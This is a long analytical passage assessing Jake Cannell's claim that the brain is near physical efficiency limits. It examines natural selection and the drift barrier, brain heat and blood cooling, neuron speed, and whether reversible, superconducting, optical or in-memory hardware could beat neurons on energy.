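Several traits that save energy in the nervous system have evolved more than once. Vertebrates, some crustaceans and some worms separately evolved insulating sheaths around their axons, though the main benefit may have been faster signals. Cannell points out that very large brains also evolved separately in primates, whales and elephants. Humans have about 20 billion neurons in the neocortex, elephants about 6 billion and long-finned pilot whales about 37 billion. All of them live for 40 years or more, which gives the benefits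 of a large brain time to make up for the energy it uses.

This is good evidence that a large brain can be worth the food it needs. It is much weaker evidence about neurons. All three groups inherited theirs from the same early mammals, so for the efficiency of a spike they are closer to one observation than to three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* explains that biologists have to correct for shared ancestry, since related species may share a trait simply because their ancestor had it.

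Comb jellies, which are simple sea animals, might provide a second case of neurons evolving. *Did neurons evolve twice?* (World Economic Forum, 2015) reports that the neuroscientist Leonid Moroz found that the standard dyes for nerve cells did not work on theirs. He came to think that neurons had evolved twice, whereas the traditional view is that they evolved once, hundreds of millions of years ago. Even if Moroz is right, both kinds of neuron began with the membranes, pumps and ion channels of single-celled ancestors, so the second origin would tell us little about whether ions are the best way to carry a signal.

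### How small a saving selection can act on

Chance also affects which genes spread. In a small population, a slightly helpful mutation can easily die out by bad luck, and a slightly harmful one can take over. Biologists call this random genetic drift. In lecture slides from 2012, the evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch puts the point where drift overwhelms selection at an advantage of about

1 / (2Nₑ)

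where Nₑ is the effective population size, the number of breeding individuals in an idealised population with the same amount of drift. He calls this point the drift barrier.

For humans, Nₑ has been roughly 10,000 over the long term, so the barrier is about one part in 20,000. Suppose that a person who needs 1% less food leaves 1% more descendants, which probably exaggerates the strength of selection. A resting body uses about 100 watts, so selection could act on any mutation that saved more than about 5 milliwatts, or one part in 4,000 of the brain's power.

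By this estimate, selection on the brain's energy use has been strong. Removing the remaining overlap between sodium and potassium currents in the spike would save about 3% of the cortex's energy, or roughly a quarter of a watt. That is about fifty times the smallest saving that selection could act on, so drift is a poor explanation for the overlap, and a trade-off or a constraint is more likely.

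Drift could still leave a lot of waste in total. A thousand separate faults that each wasted just under 5 milliwatts would together waste almost 5 watts, about a quarter of the brain's supply. But drift could not explain a brain that uses a thousand or a million times more energy than necessary. Eliminating that much waste would save almost all of the brain's 20 watts, and selection would have favoured even a small step in that direction. If the brain is that inefficient, the likely reason is that no series of small, useful mutations leads to a far more efficient one.

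By the same estimate, selection would not reach the thermodynamic minimum even if every design were available. If each synaptic event erased one bit, the Landauer bound for the whole brain would be 0.3 to 3 microwatts. Food savings would stop mattering at about 5 milliwatts, more than a thousand times higher. Selection could get closer only if the savings went into a bigger or busier brain, where energy would matter again.

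### A perfect enzyme and an imperfect copier

Biologists have found some molecular machinery that works near the physical optimum and some that does not. Triosephosphate isomerase is an enzyme that helps break down sugar in animals, fungi, plants and some bacteria. In 1976 the biochemists John Albery and Jeremy Knowles called it catalytically "perfect", and the Stanford entry cites this as the standard claim that a molecule is optimal. The enzyme converts its target molecules about as fast as they drift into it through the surrounding water, so improving its chemistry would barely speed it up.

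The machinery that copies DNA is also very accurate, but less accurate than it could be. Lynch's *Mutation, Drift, and the Origin of Subcellular Features* reports that mutation rates per site in the genome vary a thousandfold across organisms, and that species with smaller effective populations have higher rates. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection favours more accurate copying. But each improvement prevents fewer harmful mutations than the one before, until the benefit of the next is too small for selection to overcome genetic drift (the drift barrier). Species with larger effective populations can evolve more accurate copying before this happens.

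The mutation rates of large animals therefore can't be a physical limit. Lynch says in his slides that he knows of no evidence that rates could not fall further. Lynch and Ackerman (2016) point out that the drift barrier also offers a simple explanation for why cells contain some error-prone copying enzymes. Those enzymes copy little DNA, so their mistakes do little harm and selection for accuracy is weaker.

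Whether selection brings machinery to its physical limit depends on whether improvements still increase fitness near that limit. Faster enzymes kept increasing fitness until diffusion limited their speed, while more accurate DNA copying stopped doing so well before it reached any chemical limit. Age doesn't explain the difference, because cells have copied DNA for at least as long as they have burned sugar. Population size also matters. The largest microbial populations have an Nₑ of around a billion, which puts their drift barrier about 100,000 times lower than ours. Large animals inherited their basic enzymes from such ancestors, which fits Cannell's view that the small machinery evolved first and turned out well.

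Sodium channels are more like the enzyme. A few genes specify them, and a small improvement in one gene applies to billions of neurons at once. Genes can't specify the brain's connections one by one, though, because the human genome contains about 6 billion bits and the brain has some 2 × 10^14 synapses. Selection can improve the rules by which synapses form, but it has far less control over the resulting connections.

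### Starting from a living cell

Biologists often picture evolution as a population climbing a landscape where height represents reproductive success. Selection moves the population uphill from where it already is, so the population may end up on a low hill, separated by a valley from a much higher one. According to the Stanford entry, a trait is "locally optimal" if it beats every alternative that does not require "redefining" the organism.

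The philosopher Ron Amundson distinguished two kinds of constraint on this process, and both probably apply to neurons. In one, better designs exist, but the intermediate steps are worse than the starting point. For example, a smaller spike would use less energy, but a mutation that shrank only the spike would make most signals fail, because the channels that detect spikes are tuned to the present voltage.

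The other kind of constraint is that the organism never produces the variant. No known mutation makes a neuron build a metal wire inside its axon, so selection has had no such variant to favour.

The best thickness for an axon depends on the parts it is made from. According to Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better*, axons are already nearly as thin as the random opening of their ion channels allows. Selection therefore seems to have reached a real minimum, but only for axons whose channels open at random. With less noisy channels, the best axon would be thinner and use less energy.

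Defenders of selection reply that constraints weaken over time because new mutations keep making new changes possible. This is plausible for the speed at which a channel shuts, which many small changes to one protein can adjust. It is much less plausible for replacing ions with some other carrier. The Stanford entry describes a proposal by Jon Wilkins and Peter Godfrey-Smith that fits this case well. They suggest that most populations may be at or near a fitness peak when compared only with similar designs, but that most of the full range of possible designs is unoccupied, often because of constraints.

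Selection also acts on the whole animal, so energy use is never the only factor. The squid uses extra sodium to escape quickly. The visual cortex of underfed mice uses less ATP, so well-fed mice use more than the minimum they need. A brain must also survive fever, infection and injury, and work while it is still growing. An engineer could ignore most of these constraints and use metal, a larger case and a separate cooling system.

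### ATP synthase and the age of neurons

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky starts from the opposite default, that biology is "simply not that efficient", especially at huge, complicated things that it began doing relatively recently. He contrasted these with ATP synthase, which he described as close to 100% efficient, more than 1.5 billion years old and a bottleneck for all metabolism. He implied that evolution can approach a limit when it has that much time and pressure, but that it usually has less of both.

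Protons crossing a membrane through ATP synthase turn a rotor that forces the ingredients of ATP together. The enzyme wastes little energy because it works close to equilibrium, where a small change in conditions would make it run backwards. A spike can't work that close to equilibrium because it has to travel in one direction and finish in about a millisecond.

The sodium–potassium pump is a fairer comparison because it also converts energy from one form to another. At typical ion concentrations and a resting potential of −60 millivolts, pushing three sodium ions out stores about 15 kT, and pulling two potassium ions in stores another 2 to 3 kT. One molecule of ATP supplies about 20 kT, so the pump stores roughly 85% of the energy. That makes it nearly as efficient as ATP synthase, although Yudkowsky blamed the brain's inefficiency on pumping. The stored energy turns to heat later, when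 the ions flow back through open channels. This loss is part of how a spike works, so a better pump would not remove it.

Neurons are hundreds of millions of years old, and ion channels are older, so Yudkowsky cannot attribute any inefficiency in neurons to a lack of time to evolve. He acknowledged the age of neurons and argued that if biology has not made even them efficient, it is unlikely to have perfected the much newer "software" for general intelligence. Whether he is right about neurons depends on which limit they are compared with. The evidence is against him if they are compared with the limit for cells that signal with ions.

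He has a better case about the software. Humans separated from chimpanzees perhaps 6 million years ago, and selection can replace genes only so fast. A review essay in Inference explains this limit, which the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out in the 1950s. For a new gene to take over, carriers of the old one must leave fewer descendants, and a species can spare only so much reproduction. Haldane's rough figure was 300 generations per replacement, which gives the human line time for about a thousand replacements. Later geneticists argued that selection can act on many genes at once, which loosens the limit considerably, but a few million years is still a short time to perfect something complicated.

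Cannell thinks evolution had little new to perfect in the human brain, which he regards as a standard primate brain, scaled up, with a few changes for language. In his view, evolution had already arrived at near-optimal learning machinery in much earlier animals. One commenter replied that his evidence concerned energy, heat and the number of processing steps, which are simple properties that had long been under selection. The commenter argued that he would need a hard case, such as language, to show that efficiency should be the default, and noted that a rat's brain would look near-optimal by the same measures, yet evolution went on to produce far more capable brains. This seems right, so the efficiency of a brain's parts is weak evidence that the mind is efficient.

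### An old dispute about perfection

Biologists have argued about this kind of reasoning since long before anyone applied it to AI. In the 1930s Ronald Fisher treated selection as the only important influence on how traits evolve, while Sewall Wright gave chance a larger part. Stephen Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked Fisher's side in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979). They complained that "adaptationists" broke an organism into separate traits, told a story about how each was useful, and accepted the story because it was plausible. They also complained that adaptationists explained imperfect traits as trade-offs with other useful traits, and so counted even the imperfections as evidence of good design.

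The same complaint applies to Cannell's post. He explains the brain's slowness as a way to save energy and its size partly as a way to shed heat. He supports both explanations with numbers, and they may well be correct. But almost any design will be on the frontier for some long enough list of measures. His claim becomes testable only when he fixes the list and says which rival designs to compare.

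The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist Steven Orzack proposed a stricter test. A researcher builds one model in which only selection matters and another that adds drift or constraints. Selection is enough to explain the trait only if the first model fits the measurements closely, fits all individuals equally well and succeeds where the second fails. After an extensive search, they found only four published analyses with the measurements the test requires, none of them about brains. The claim that unreliable synapses are optimal would fail the test, because a rival explanation fits the same recordings.

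A weaker kind of adaptationism is easier to defend. It holds that looking for good design is an efficient way to begin an investigation, even if the design turns out to be poor. Potochnik (2009), in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, argues that biologists can use optimality models without assuming that selection is all-powerful. The squid's factor of four shows how this approach can help, because assuming that selection would remove so much waste in mammals would have led to a more accurate estimate than the early energy budgets gave.

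### Which limit selection could reach

Natural selection gives good reason to expect neurons to use close to the least energy possible for a device built like a neuron. The case is strongest for parts that all neurons share, such as sodium channels, which are old, specified by few genes and harmful when defective. It is weaker for the brain's wiring and weaker still for recent abilities.

Selection would become too weak to reduce energy use further at a level far above the thermodynamic minimum. The least energy for a reliable irreversible device is a slightly more plausible target, because it is half an electronvolt, about what one ATP provides, and proteins do work near that scale. But a spike moves millions of ions per millimetre of axon, and selection could reduce that number greatly only if cells had some other way to send a signal.

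The argument also gives some support to the claim that the brain lies on a Pareto frontier, if the frontier includes only brains that living tissue can form. Even then, drift and valleys in the fitness landscape could leave a brain somewhat short of the best design. Cannell's own frontier includes every practical 10-watt machine, so his claim also requires that engineers have no materials or methods much better than those available to a cell. Evolutionary history has no bearing on that premise, because selection never acted on designs that used materials or methods unavailable to cells.

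## Do heat and energy fix the brain's size and speed?

Cannell thinks the brain's small power supply explains two features that look like room for improvement, its bulk and its slow neurons. He argues that a much smaller brain would overheat and a much faster one would need more power than an animal can provide. His heat calculation contains an error and leaves out cooling by blood. The arithmetic in his speed argument is correct, but the argument depends on his earlier claims about energy.

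### How small could a brain be?

*Brain Efficiency* starts by estimating the least space the brain's parts could occupy. In Cannell's model an 8-bit synapse needs about 100,000 charge carriers, and he allows each a cubic nanometre. If one synapse in ten is that large, the brain's 2 × 10^14 synapses fill about 2 cubic millimetres. A billion metres of wire one nanometre thick would add about one more. The brain takes up about a million cubic millimetres, which is about 300,000 times this minimum in volume, or about 70 times in radius. Cannell rounds the radius figure to 100 but thinks a factor of 10 is more likely, since wires that carry fast signals over long distances have to be thicker.

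This is a minimum for any machine, and neurons cannot get near it. Karbowski (2009), in *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size*, cites earlier work in which channel noise prevents axons from being narrower than about 0.1 micrometres. The average axon in the cortex is about 0.3 micrometres wide, so living tissue might shrink threefold but not tenfold.

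### The estimate that boils blood

Cannell thinks heat helps to explain why the brain is larger than this minimum. He divides 10 watts by a surface of 0.01 square metres and gets 1,000 watts per square metre, about the strength of sunlight on the ground. He then uses the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which gives the temperature at which a surface radiates away a certain amount of power:

T = (power per unit area ÷ σ)^(1/4), where σ = 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin⁴

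The temperature comes to 364 kelvin (91 °C), which he describes as hot enough to boil the blood if nothing cooled it. By his figures, shrinking the radius tenfold at the same power raises the temperature to about 1,180 kelvin, and shrinking it a hundredfold raises it to 3,750.

Cannell's surface area is wrong, because he gives the brain a radius of 10 centimetres and a sphere of that radius has a surface of 0.126 square metres. He seems to have squared the radius without multiplying by 4π. His formula also ignores the heat a warm room radiates back. The table corrects both mistakes for a room at 300 kelvin (27 °C). Its last two rows use a sphere with the brain's actual volume of about a litre, since a sphere with a 10-centimetre radius would hold more than four.

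| Assumptions | Watts per square metre | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Cannell: 10 watts, 0.01 square metres, no room | 1,000 | 91 °C |
| 10 watts, radius 10 cm | 80 | 39 °C |
| 10 watts, radius 6.2 cm | 207 | 56 °C |
| 20 watts, radius 6.2 cm | 414 | 79 °C |

If only the area and the room were corrected, the brain would have a mild fever. The last row is the fairest, because all 20 watts end up as heat. A brain that could only radiate would still be fatally hot, so Cannell is right that the brain needs active cooling. But every brain has active cooling, so the radiation estimate is weak evidence of how small one could be.

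### What the blood carries away

*Cerebrovascular regulation during heat stress* (Ito and Shibasaki, 2026) puts the brain's blood supply at about 700 millilitres a minute. Warming a litre of blood by one degree takes about 3,800 joules, so this flow removes 44 watts for every degree the blood warms. Twenty watts of heat would warm the blood by 0.45 °C. Ito and Shibasaki report that blood leaves the brain 0.3 to 0.5 °C warmer than it enters, and *Thermoregulatory responses in exercising rats* cites a measurement of 0.33 °C in people at rest.

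*Brain temperature and its fundamental properties* gives a separate but similar estimate of the brain's heat, 0.66 joules per gram per minute. That comes to about 15 watts for a 1.4-kilogram brain and would warm the blood by 0.35 °C.

The temperature rise has to be small because the blood that removes the heat also delivers the oxygen that produces it. Burning glucose releases about 20 joules for each millilitre of oxygen. Arterial blood holds about 200 millilitres of oxygen per litre, so the oxygen in a litre can release at most 4,000 joules, enough to warm that blood by about one degree. A tissue that gets its oxygen from the blood can't heat that blood by much more than this, however small or active the tissue is. If a brain's activity outgrew its blood supply, it would run out of oxygen long before it overheated.

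Karbowski reached a similar conclusion with a model of the whole brain. He compares the blood to the coolant in an engine, and for large brains his formula for the temperature deep inside does not contain the brain's radius at all:

brain temperature − blood temperature ≈ power ÷ (heat capacity of blood × blood flow)

He calculated that the deep brain is 0.1 to 0.2 °C warmer than the arriving blood in every species he analysed except the mouse. The measured differences are slightly larger, probably because he counted only the heat from sodium pumps. Near the surface, the brain is cooler than the blood, which warms it. In humans this cooler layer is only about 4 millimetres deep.

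He also asked how thin the brain's fibres could be before it overheated. Thinner fibres pack more membrane into the same space, so they let in more sodium and produce more heat. If the brain could be at most 5 °C warmer than the blood, the fibres could be about ten times thinner than they are. But noise would stop axons from working well before they became that thin. Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, concluded that heat is not the main constraint on the brain's wiring or its size.

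Brains overheat mostly because the whole body does. Ito and Shibasaki report that when passive heating raises body temperature by about 2 °C, the brain's blood flow falls by about 20% and its oxygen use rises by about 20%. Together these changes widen the temperature gap between brain and blood by half, or roughly 0.2 °C, while the blood arrives 2 °C warmer. Cannell calls sweating over the whole skin a key adaptation for large brains. It surely helps, but a person running produces several hundred watts of heat, and the brain's 20 watts are a small part of what the skin has to shed.

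### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who writes on LessWrong, attacked the heat argument in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. He said that it "basically just fails", because brains and chips lose heat by touching something cooler and hardly at all by radiating. He also thought that Cannell had forgotten his own model of wires, in which a smaller brain has shorter wires and uses less power. Wentworth's replacement balances the heat produced against the heat conducted away, both per unit of surface:

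C₁ × T × R ÷ R² = C₂ × (T − T₀) ÷ R

R is the brain's radius, T is its temperature, T₀ is the coolant's temperature, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. On the left, power grows with wire length, and so with R, while surface area grows with R². On the right, heat has to cross a layer whose thickness also grows with R. Every R cancels, so a brain half the size would be no hotter. Wentworth said he was not confident that this would work in practice, and that he trusted the step about the layer's thickness least.

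Cannell replied that shrinking a brain shortens its wires but doesn't change the energy used at its synapses. This affects how hot the brain gets. If a solid ball produces heat evenly and has no coolant running through it, its centre is hotter than its surface by P ÷ (8πkR), where P is the power, R is the radius and k measures how well the material conducts heat. The table shows what happens when the radius shrinks tenfold.

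| Share of power that falls with wire length | Total power | Power per unit of surface | Temperature rise at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (Wentworth) | one tenth | 10 times | unchanged |
| Half | 55% | 55 times | 5.5 times |
| None (the estimate in Cannell's post) | unchanged | 100 times | 10 times |

Cannell's own figures for wires and synapses are similar, which puts the brain he describes near the middle row. In living cortex, synapses use more energy than spikes, so his position is stronger on this point.

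The formula also implies that without blood flow, the centre of a 20-watt brain would be about 26 °C hotter than its surface, since brain tissue conducts heat about as well as water. In a brain a tenth as wide with the same power, the same 700 millilitres of blood a minute would have to pass through one cubic centimetre of tissue. Capillaries take up only 1 to 2% of the cortex, according to Karbowski's review, so blood would spend about a thousandth of a second in them instead of the present second or two. Wider capillaries would slow the blood down but leave less room for synapses. A living brain therefore could not be a tenth as wide at its present power, though the limit comes from blood flow rather than temperature.

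An engineer has much more freedom. Wentworth suggested cooling with liquid nitrogen, and Cannell answered that refrigeration takes extra energy. Wentworth accepted that this roughly cancels any saving from running cold, since a machine at a tenth of the temperature would have a Landauer bound ten times lower but would need nine times its own power to pump the heat out.

Exotic cooling isn't necessary, though. A machine that can run 50 °C hotter than its coolant could shed 20 watts into 6 millilitres of water a minute, less than a hundredth of the brain's blood flow. Cannell says graphics chips were approaching a million watts per square metre in 2021. With the area corrected, a 10-watt brain with a hundredth of the radius would give off about 800,000 watts per square metre.

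Cannell explained that he had meant the radiation figure only as the temperature a device would reach with no other cooling, as in a vacuum. He added that how temperature scales with size was not one of his core claims, and that correcting it probably wouldn't change his conclusion much. Another commenter took the section to mean only that cooling uses a lot of an animal's resources, so the brain's size need not be an oversight by evolution. Wentworth tentatively accepted this reading, but replied that a constraint on animals is weak evidence about engineered hardware. The heat claim seems to hold for living tissue but not for machines in general.

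### Why neurons are slow

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres a second. Chips switch about a billion times a second, and their signals travel at roughly half the speed of light. Cannell notes that chips are about a million times faster on both measures, so a signal covers roughly 10 centimetres per step in both the brain and a chip.

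He doesn't blame the brain's low voltage. By his estimate, transistors at the 70 millivolts that neurons use could still switch at megahertz rates, a thousand times faster than neurons. His explanation is the power supply:

power = number of synapses × uses per second × energy per use

If the energy per operation stays the same, running the same brain a thousand times faster takes a thousand times the power, so 10 watts becomes 10 kilowatts. At a million times the speed, it becomes 10 megawatts. A litre-sized machine could probably be cooled at 10 kilowatts, since a few litres of water a minute would carry off the heat. At 10 megawatts it would need almost 50 litres a second, even if the water warmed by 50 °C.

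With 10 watts and a fixed energy per use, a designer can only choose how to divide about 10^14 uses a second among synapses. One choice is 2 × 10^14 synapses that each work once every two seconds, as in the brain. Another is 100,000 synapses that each work a billion times a second. Cannell argues that the larger memory is better because a learner has to store what it has experienced. He estimates that a person takes in about 10^15 bits in a lifetime, after compression, and that the synapses hold about as many. The match could easily be a coincidence, since each number is a product of rough guesses and a learner doesn't have to keep everything it sees. But the general point is persuasive, because a mind with 100,000 synapses could not know much, however fast it ran.

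The formula limits how much work a brain can do on average, but not how long each step takes. A brain running on ten watts uses 88 kilowatt-hours in a year. A copy running a million times faster would do the same thinking in 32 seconds and use the same amount of energy. An animal could also react in a hundredth of the usual time and then rest, with no change in its average power. So the energy budget alone does not explain why each step takes the brain about 10 milliseconds. Present transistors couldn't easily save power by resting between bursts of work at 70 millivolts, because nearly as much current would flow through them at rest as at work.

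The properties of axons explain the delay better. According to Karbowski's review, an axon without myelin must be four times thicker to carry signals twice as fast, and it then uses four times the energy. It would also take up 16 times the volume. Cannell's formula assumes that an operation uses no more energy when it is faster, so it underestimates the advantage of slower signals in living tissue.

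Metal wires don't face this trade-off. Nathan Helm-Burger, who worked for Cannell at the time, agreed in the prize thread that the brain is very energy efficient. But he thought the question missed the point, because a designer could improve the brain in other ways, such as by replacing slow axons with something nearly as fast as wires.

The weakest part of the speed argument is its assumption about the energy per use. Cannell says the brain has to be slow because it already operates near the thermodynamic limit, but that is the claim in dispute. If a machine could do a synapse's work for a thousandth of the energy, it could run a thousand times faster than the brain on 10 watts. Cannell's own formula for synapses allows a reduction of about that size at the precision that Bartol and colleagues measured. So the brain's slowness isn't separate evidence that its energy use is near a limit.

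Cannell concludes that a superintelligence on ordinary hardware could not think much faster than an artificial brain on "equivalent hardware at the same clock rate". Wentworth pointed out that the last four words rule out any difference in hardware speed by definition. Cannell answered that he had never denied that digital minds could be faster. He estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than a brain during training. He meant that the brain needs very few steps to reach an answer, so a faster mind would have to take its steps more quickly rather than take many fewer of them.

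## Could very different hardware do the same work for much less energy?

Cannell's account of why neurons are slow, like most of his argument, covers only what he calls conventional computers, the irreversible kind that people know how to build now. He set reversible computers aside partly because, he said, the field consisted of roughly Michael Frank and some graduate students.

For conventional chips, Frank's own work partly supports him. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023), a set of slides on the transistor technology that nearly all chips use, estimates that the brain spends about 29 femtojoules per synaptic event, assuming 7 × 10^14 events a second and counting all 20 watts the brain uses. The slides give 253 femtojoules for an 8-bit operation on Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time, though the power and speed they list work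 out to 177. Frank and Edwards expect conventional transistors to become only 2 to 12 times more energy-efficient before thermal noise prevents further gains, far less than the 200 times that Ho and colleagues allowed. IBM's newest process is a typical step. It is up to 70% more energy-efficient than its predecessor and could reach the market within about five years, according to *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026).

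The brain's energy efficiency looks close to the best that conventional chips will reach. How much that matters depends on how far off unconventional chips are.

### Getting the charge back

A chip loses ½CV² each time it suddenly charges a wire of capacitance C to a voltage V. Adiabatic logic raises the supply voltage gradually instead. If a steady current I charges the wire through a resistance R over a time t, then I = CV/t, and

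heat = I²Rt = (RC/t) × CV²

Charging over a time 100 times longer than RC cuts the loss to a fiftieth of ½CV². Doubling the time halves the heat, which is the same trade between speed and energy as in a slow erasure.

The circuit must then return the charge to the supply, which is why the logic has to be reversible. Charge can flow back only through a switch set according to the bit on the wire. If the circuit has discarded the information that determines the bit, it can't set the switch, and the charge drains away as heat. A reversible circuit therefore keeps its inputs until it has run the calculation backwards and emptied its wires. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for converting ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones, counts the overheads as extra wires, leftover outputs and the steps needed to undo them.

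The power supply also has to take the energy back. It is usually a resonator, in which energy moves back and forth between an inductor and the chip's capacitance.

The best-documented measurement comes from Ice River, a test chip made by Vaire Computing, a London company that now employs Frank. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in August 2025 the chip drew about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Frank called it the first to put reversible logic and a resonating supply on the same piece of silicon.

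Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines a recovery factor as the energy used by the logic divided by the energy lost in each cycle. An ordinary chip has a factor of 1, and the share of energy recovered is one minus the reciprocal of the factor. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives the Ice River chip's factors at 500 megahertz as 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. The chip therefore recovered 44% of the energy in the capacitors and 29% in the adder, compared with the 50% that simulations had predicted.

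A 29% saving is tiny compared with the factors of thousands in this debate. Hannah Earley, Vaire's co-founder, told eeNews Europe that the company's engineers had put most of their effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple. A later chip should therefore do better. FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, and quotes theoretical gains of up to 4,000 times.

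Simulated results range between those numbers. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) finds savings of up to about fivefold in a modern process, but at reduced speeds and at raised voltages, which make ordinary logic look less efficient than it could be. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) models a circuit that recycles 29/30 of its energy, a recovery factor of 30.

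Frank and Edwards calculate how much energy standard transistors could save with adiabatic logic, which charges circuits gradually. Slowing the circuit reduces the charging loss but increases the leakage loss per operation, because transistors leak all the time. The total is lowest when the two losses are equal. At that point adiabatic logic uses up to about 100 times less energy per switching event than the best conventional logic, or 400 times less if both run at the same low voltage. The lowest energy in their model is 9.9 × 10^-20 joules, or about 0.6 electronvolts, for a logic gate switching with a typical wiring load.

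This can be compared with a synapse. If an 8-bit multiplier switches 512 times, the energy is

512 × 9.9 × 10^-20 ≈ 5 × 10^-17 joules

which is about a thirtieth of Cannell's minimum for a synaptic event. The same multiplier built from conventional transistors at the end of the industry's roadmap would use about 1.2 × 10^-13 joules, roughly what the brain spends. The model leaves out some of the leakage and all the overheads of reversible design. But those overheads would have to multiply the energy thirtyfold just to bring the reversible multiplier up to Cannell's figure.

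These energy savings require running circuits more slowly. The lowest energies occur when each chip runs on about 10 milliwatts. *RENESIS* estimates that energy use falls roughly in proportion to speed, so a hundredfold saving needs about a hundred times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time. Vaire expects to pack chips more densely because they stay cool, but the extra silicon still costs money. The approach suits work that can be split among many slow parts, as it is in the brain and, as Quanta Magazine (2025) explains, in much of AI.

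Brains don't seem to use this technique. One reason, Frank told Open Philanthropy in 2020, is that neurons rely on diffusion, which lacks the inertia that engineers can use to carry a signal with little loss.

### Switches that work at millivolts

A machine could also use much smaller signals while still dissipating their energy. In the appendix to *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes lists ways to run wires at under a millivolt, even though transistors need several hundred.

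Some designs keep the transistor and put a tiny voltage converter in front of it. In one, a voltage makes a block of piezoelectric material change shape, which squeezes a second block and produces a larger voltage there. A group at IBM worked on this but seems to have stopped. Ferroelectric materials can also amplify a voltage under some conditions.

Other designs replace the transistor. The energy barrier in a switch is the voltage times the charge that has to cross it, which in a transistor is one electron. A mechanical relay, which bends a tiny arm until two contacts touch, could carry a thousand electrons' worth of charge on the arm. One millivolt would then give an energy of one electronvolt, well above thermal noise. In tunnelling transistors, electrons tunnel through a barrier instead of going over it, though Byrnes is not certain that these work even in theory. Another kind of switch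 uses a current to flip a small magnet, whose direction changes the resistance of a connection. These switches work and are fast, but the difference in resistance between on and off is still too small.

Byrnes thinks several of these rest on sound physics and says some have worked in laboratory demonstrations. But relay contacts tend to stick, and mechanical switches are slow. Slowness would matter less in a machine meant to match neurons, because a relay that switched 20,000 times a second would be too slow for a phone but still faster than any nerve cell.

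The saving for a whole chip would also be smaller than Byrnes's factor of a million, because that factor applies only to wires. If wires take 90% of a chip's power, eliminating their losses would make the chip ten times more efficient. Larger savings would require changing the switches as well, which favours the relay over the converter.

Cannell predicted that none of these routes would beat his minimum for dense wiring unless it also used reversible circuits. A millivolt relay that discards its charge on every cycle is irreversible, so his claim covers it, but the only principle he offered for why it couldn't beat the minimum was the tile model.

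### Light

An optical link turns a bit into light, guides it through glass or silicon and detects it at the other end. Very little of the light is lost on the way, so nearly all the energy is used at the two ends and the total hardly depends on distance. In 2025 engineers at Columbia University reported a link between chips whose transmitter and receiver circuits used about 120 femtojoules per bit. A chip wire uses between 11 and 100 femtojoules per bit for each millimetre, so such a link saves energy only over distances beyond about 1 to 11 millimetres, which is longer than most wires on a chip.

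Optical links also take up more space than wires, because light has a wavelength of around a micrometre and a guide for it has to be several times wider than the finest metal wires. Cannell left optics out for this reason, and Byrnes agrees with the conclusion. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that nobody seemed to have even a plan for optical links efficient enough to replace more than 90% of the wiring inside a chip. Optics could help a great deal between chips, where AI hardware moves its weights around, but some of Cannell's critics claimed more than that.

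### Cold

Superconductors carry current without resistance. They have to be kept extremely cold, and the refrigerator's energy belongs in the sum. An ideal refrigerator that removes heat Q at a temperature T_c and releases it at room temperature T_h needs work of

W = Q × (T_h − T_c) / T_c

Moving heat from 4 kelvin to 300 kelvin takes at least 74 joules of work per joule removed, so each joule a device dissipates at 4 kelvin requires at least 75 joules in total. The Landauer bound is also 75 times lower at 4 kelvin than at 300 kelvin, so cooling alone saves no energy, as with Wentworth's liquid nitrogen. A superconducting device can use less total energy than a room-temperature device only if it operates closer to the Landauer bound for its own temperature.

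Some very different hardware does come close to the physical minimum. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports on a memory bit held by a single vortex, a whirlpool of current in a superconductor. At −269 °C, flipping the bit takes an estimated five times the minimum energy. If that means the minimum at the bit's own temperature, each flip takes about 2 × 10^-22 joules, or 1.4 × 10^-20 joules including the energy for ideal cooling.

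The estimate is relevant to Cannell's claim that a reliable bit needs about one electronvolt at room temperature. If the barrier holding the bit were only five times the Landauer bound, heat would flip the bit about 3% of the time. A dependable memory of this kind must therefore have a higher barrier and lose much less energy than the barrier's height.

But cooling cuts the claimed millionfold advantage over ordinary chips to about 13,000-fold with an ideal refrigerator, and to about 3,400-fold with one that reaches a quarter of the ideal efficiency. The other obstacle is size. *Word and bit line operation of a 1x1 μm2 superconducting vortex-based memory*, from Stockholm University, describes a cell one micrometre across. Storing 10^15 bits, about what Cannell attributes to the brain's synapses, would take 1,000 square metres of such cells in a single layer. Cells a tenth as wide would still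 need 10 square metres, all kept at 4 kelvin.

Logic is further behind than memory. In *Attojoule superconducting thermal logic and memories*, Wang et al. (2025) built a switch in which a tiny heater warms a superconducting channel until it stops superconducting. Each switching event takes attojoules (10^-18 joules), but whole gates such as AND and OR used a few femtojoules. Including the energy for ideal cooling, an elementary logic operation takes a few hundred femtojoules, at least as much as the brain uses for an entire synaptic event.

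Reversible circuits can be superconducting too. Physicists have reported registers that dissipate less energy than the Landauer bound each time they shift a bit, which is possible because moving a bit doesn't erase any information. A register with less uniform parts dissipated about 16 times the bound.

### Multiplying inside the memory

Analog in-memory chips are the engineered hardware most similar to Cannell's model of a synapse. They store each weight as the conductance of a small device in a grid. Input voltages go in along the rows, each device passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents in a column add up by themselves. The grid does thousands of multiply-accumulates at once without fetching any weights, and Cannell blamed that fetching for making graphics chips so bad at running brain-sized networks.

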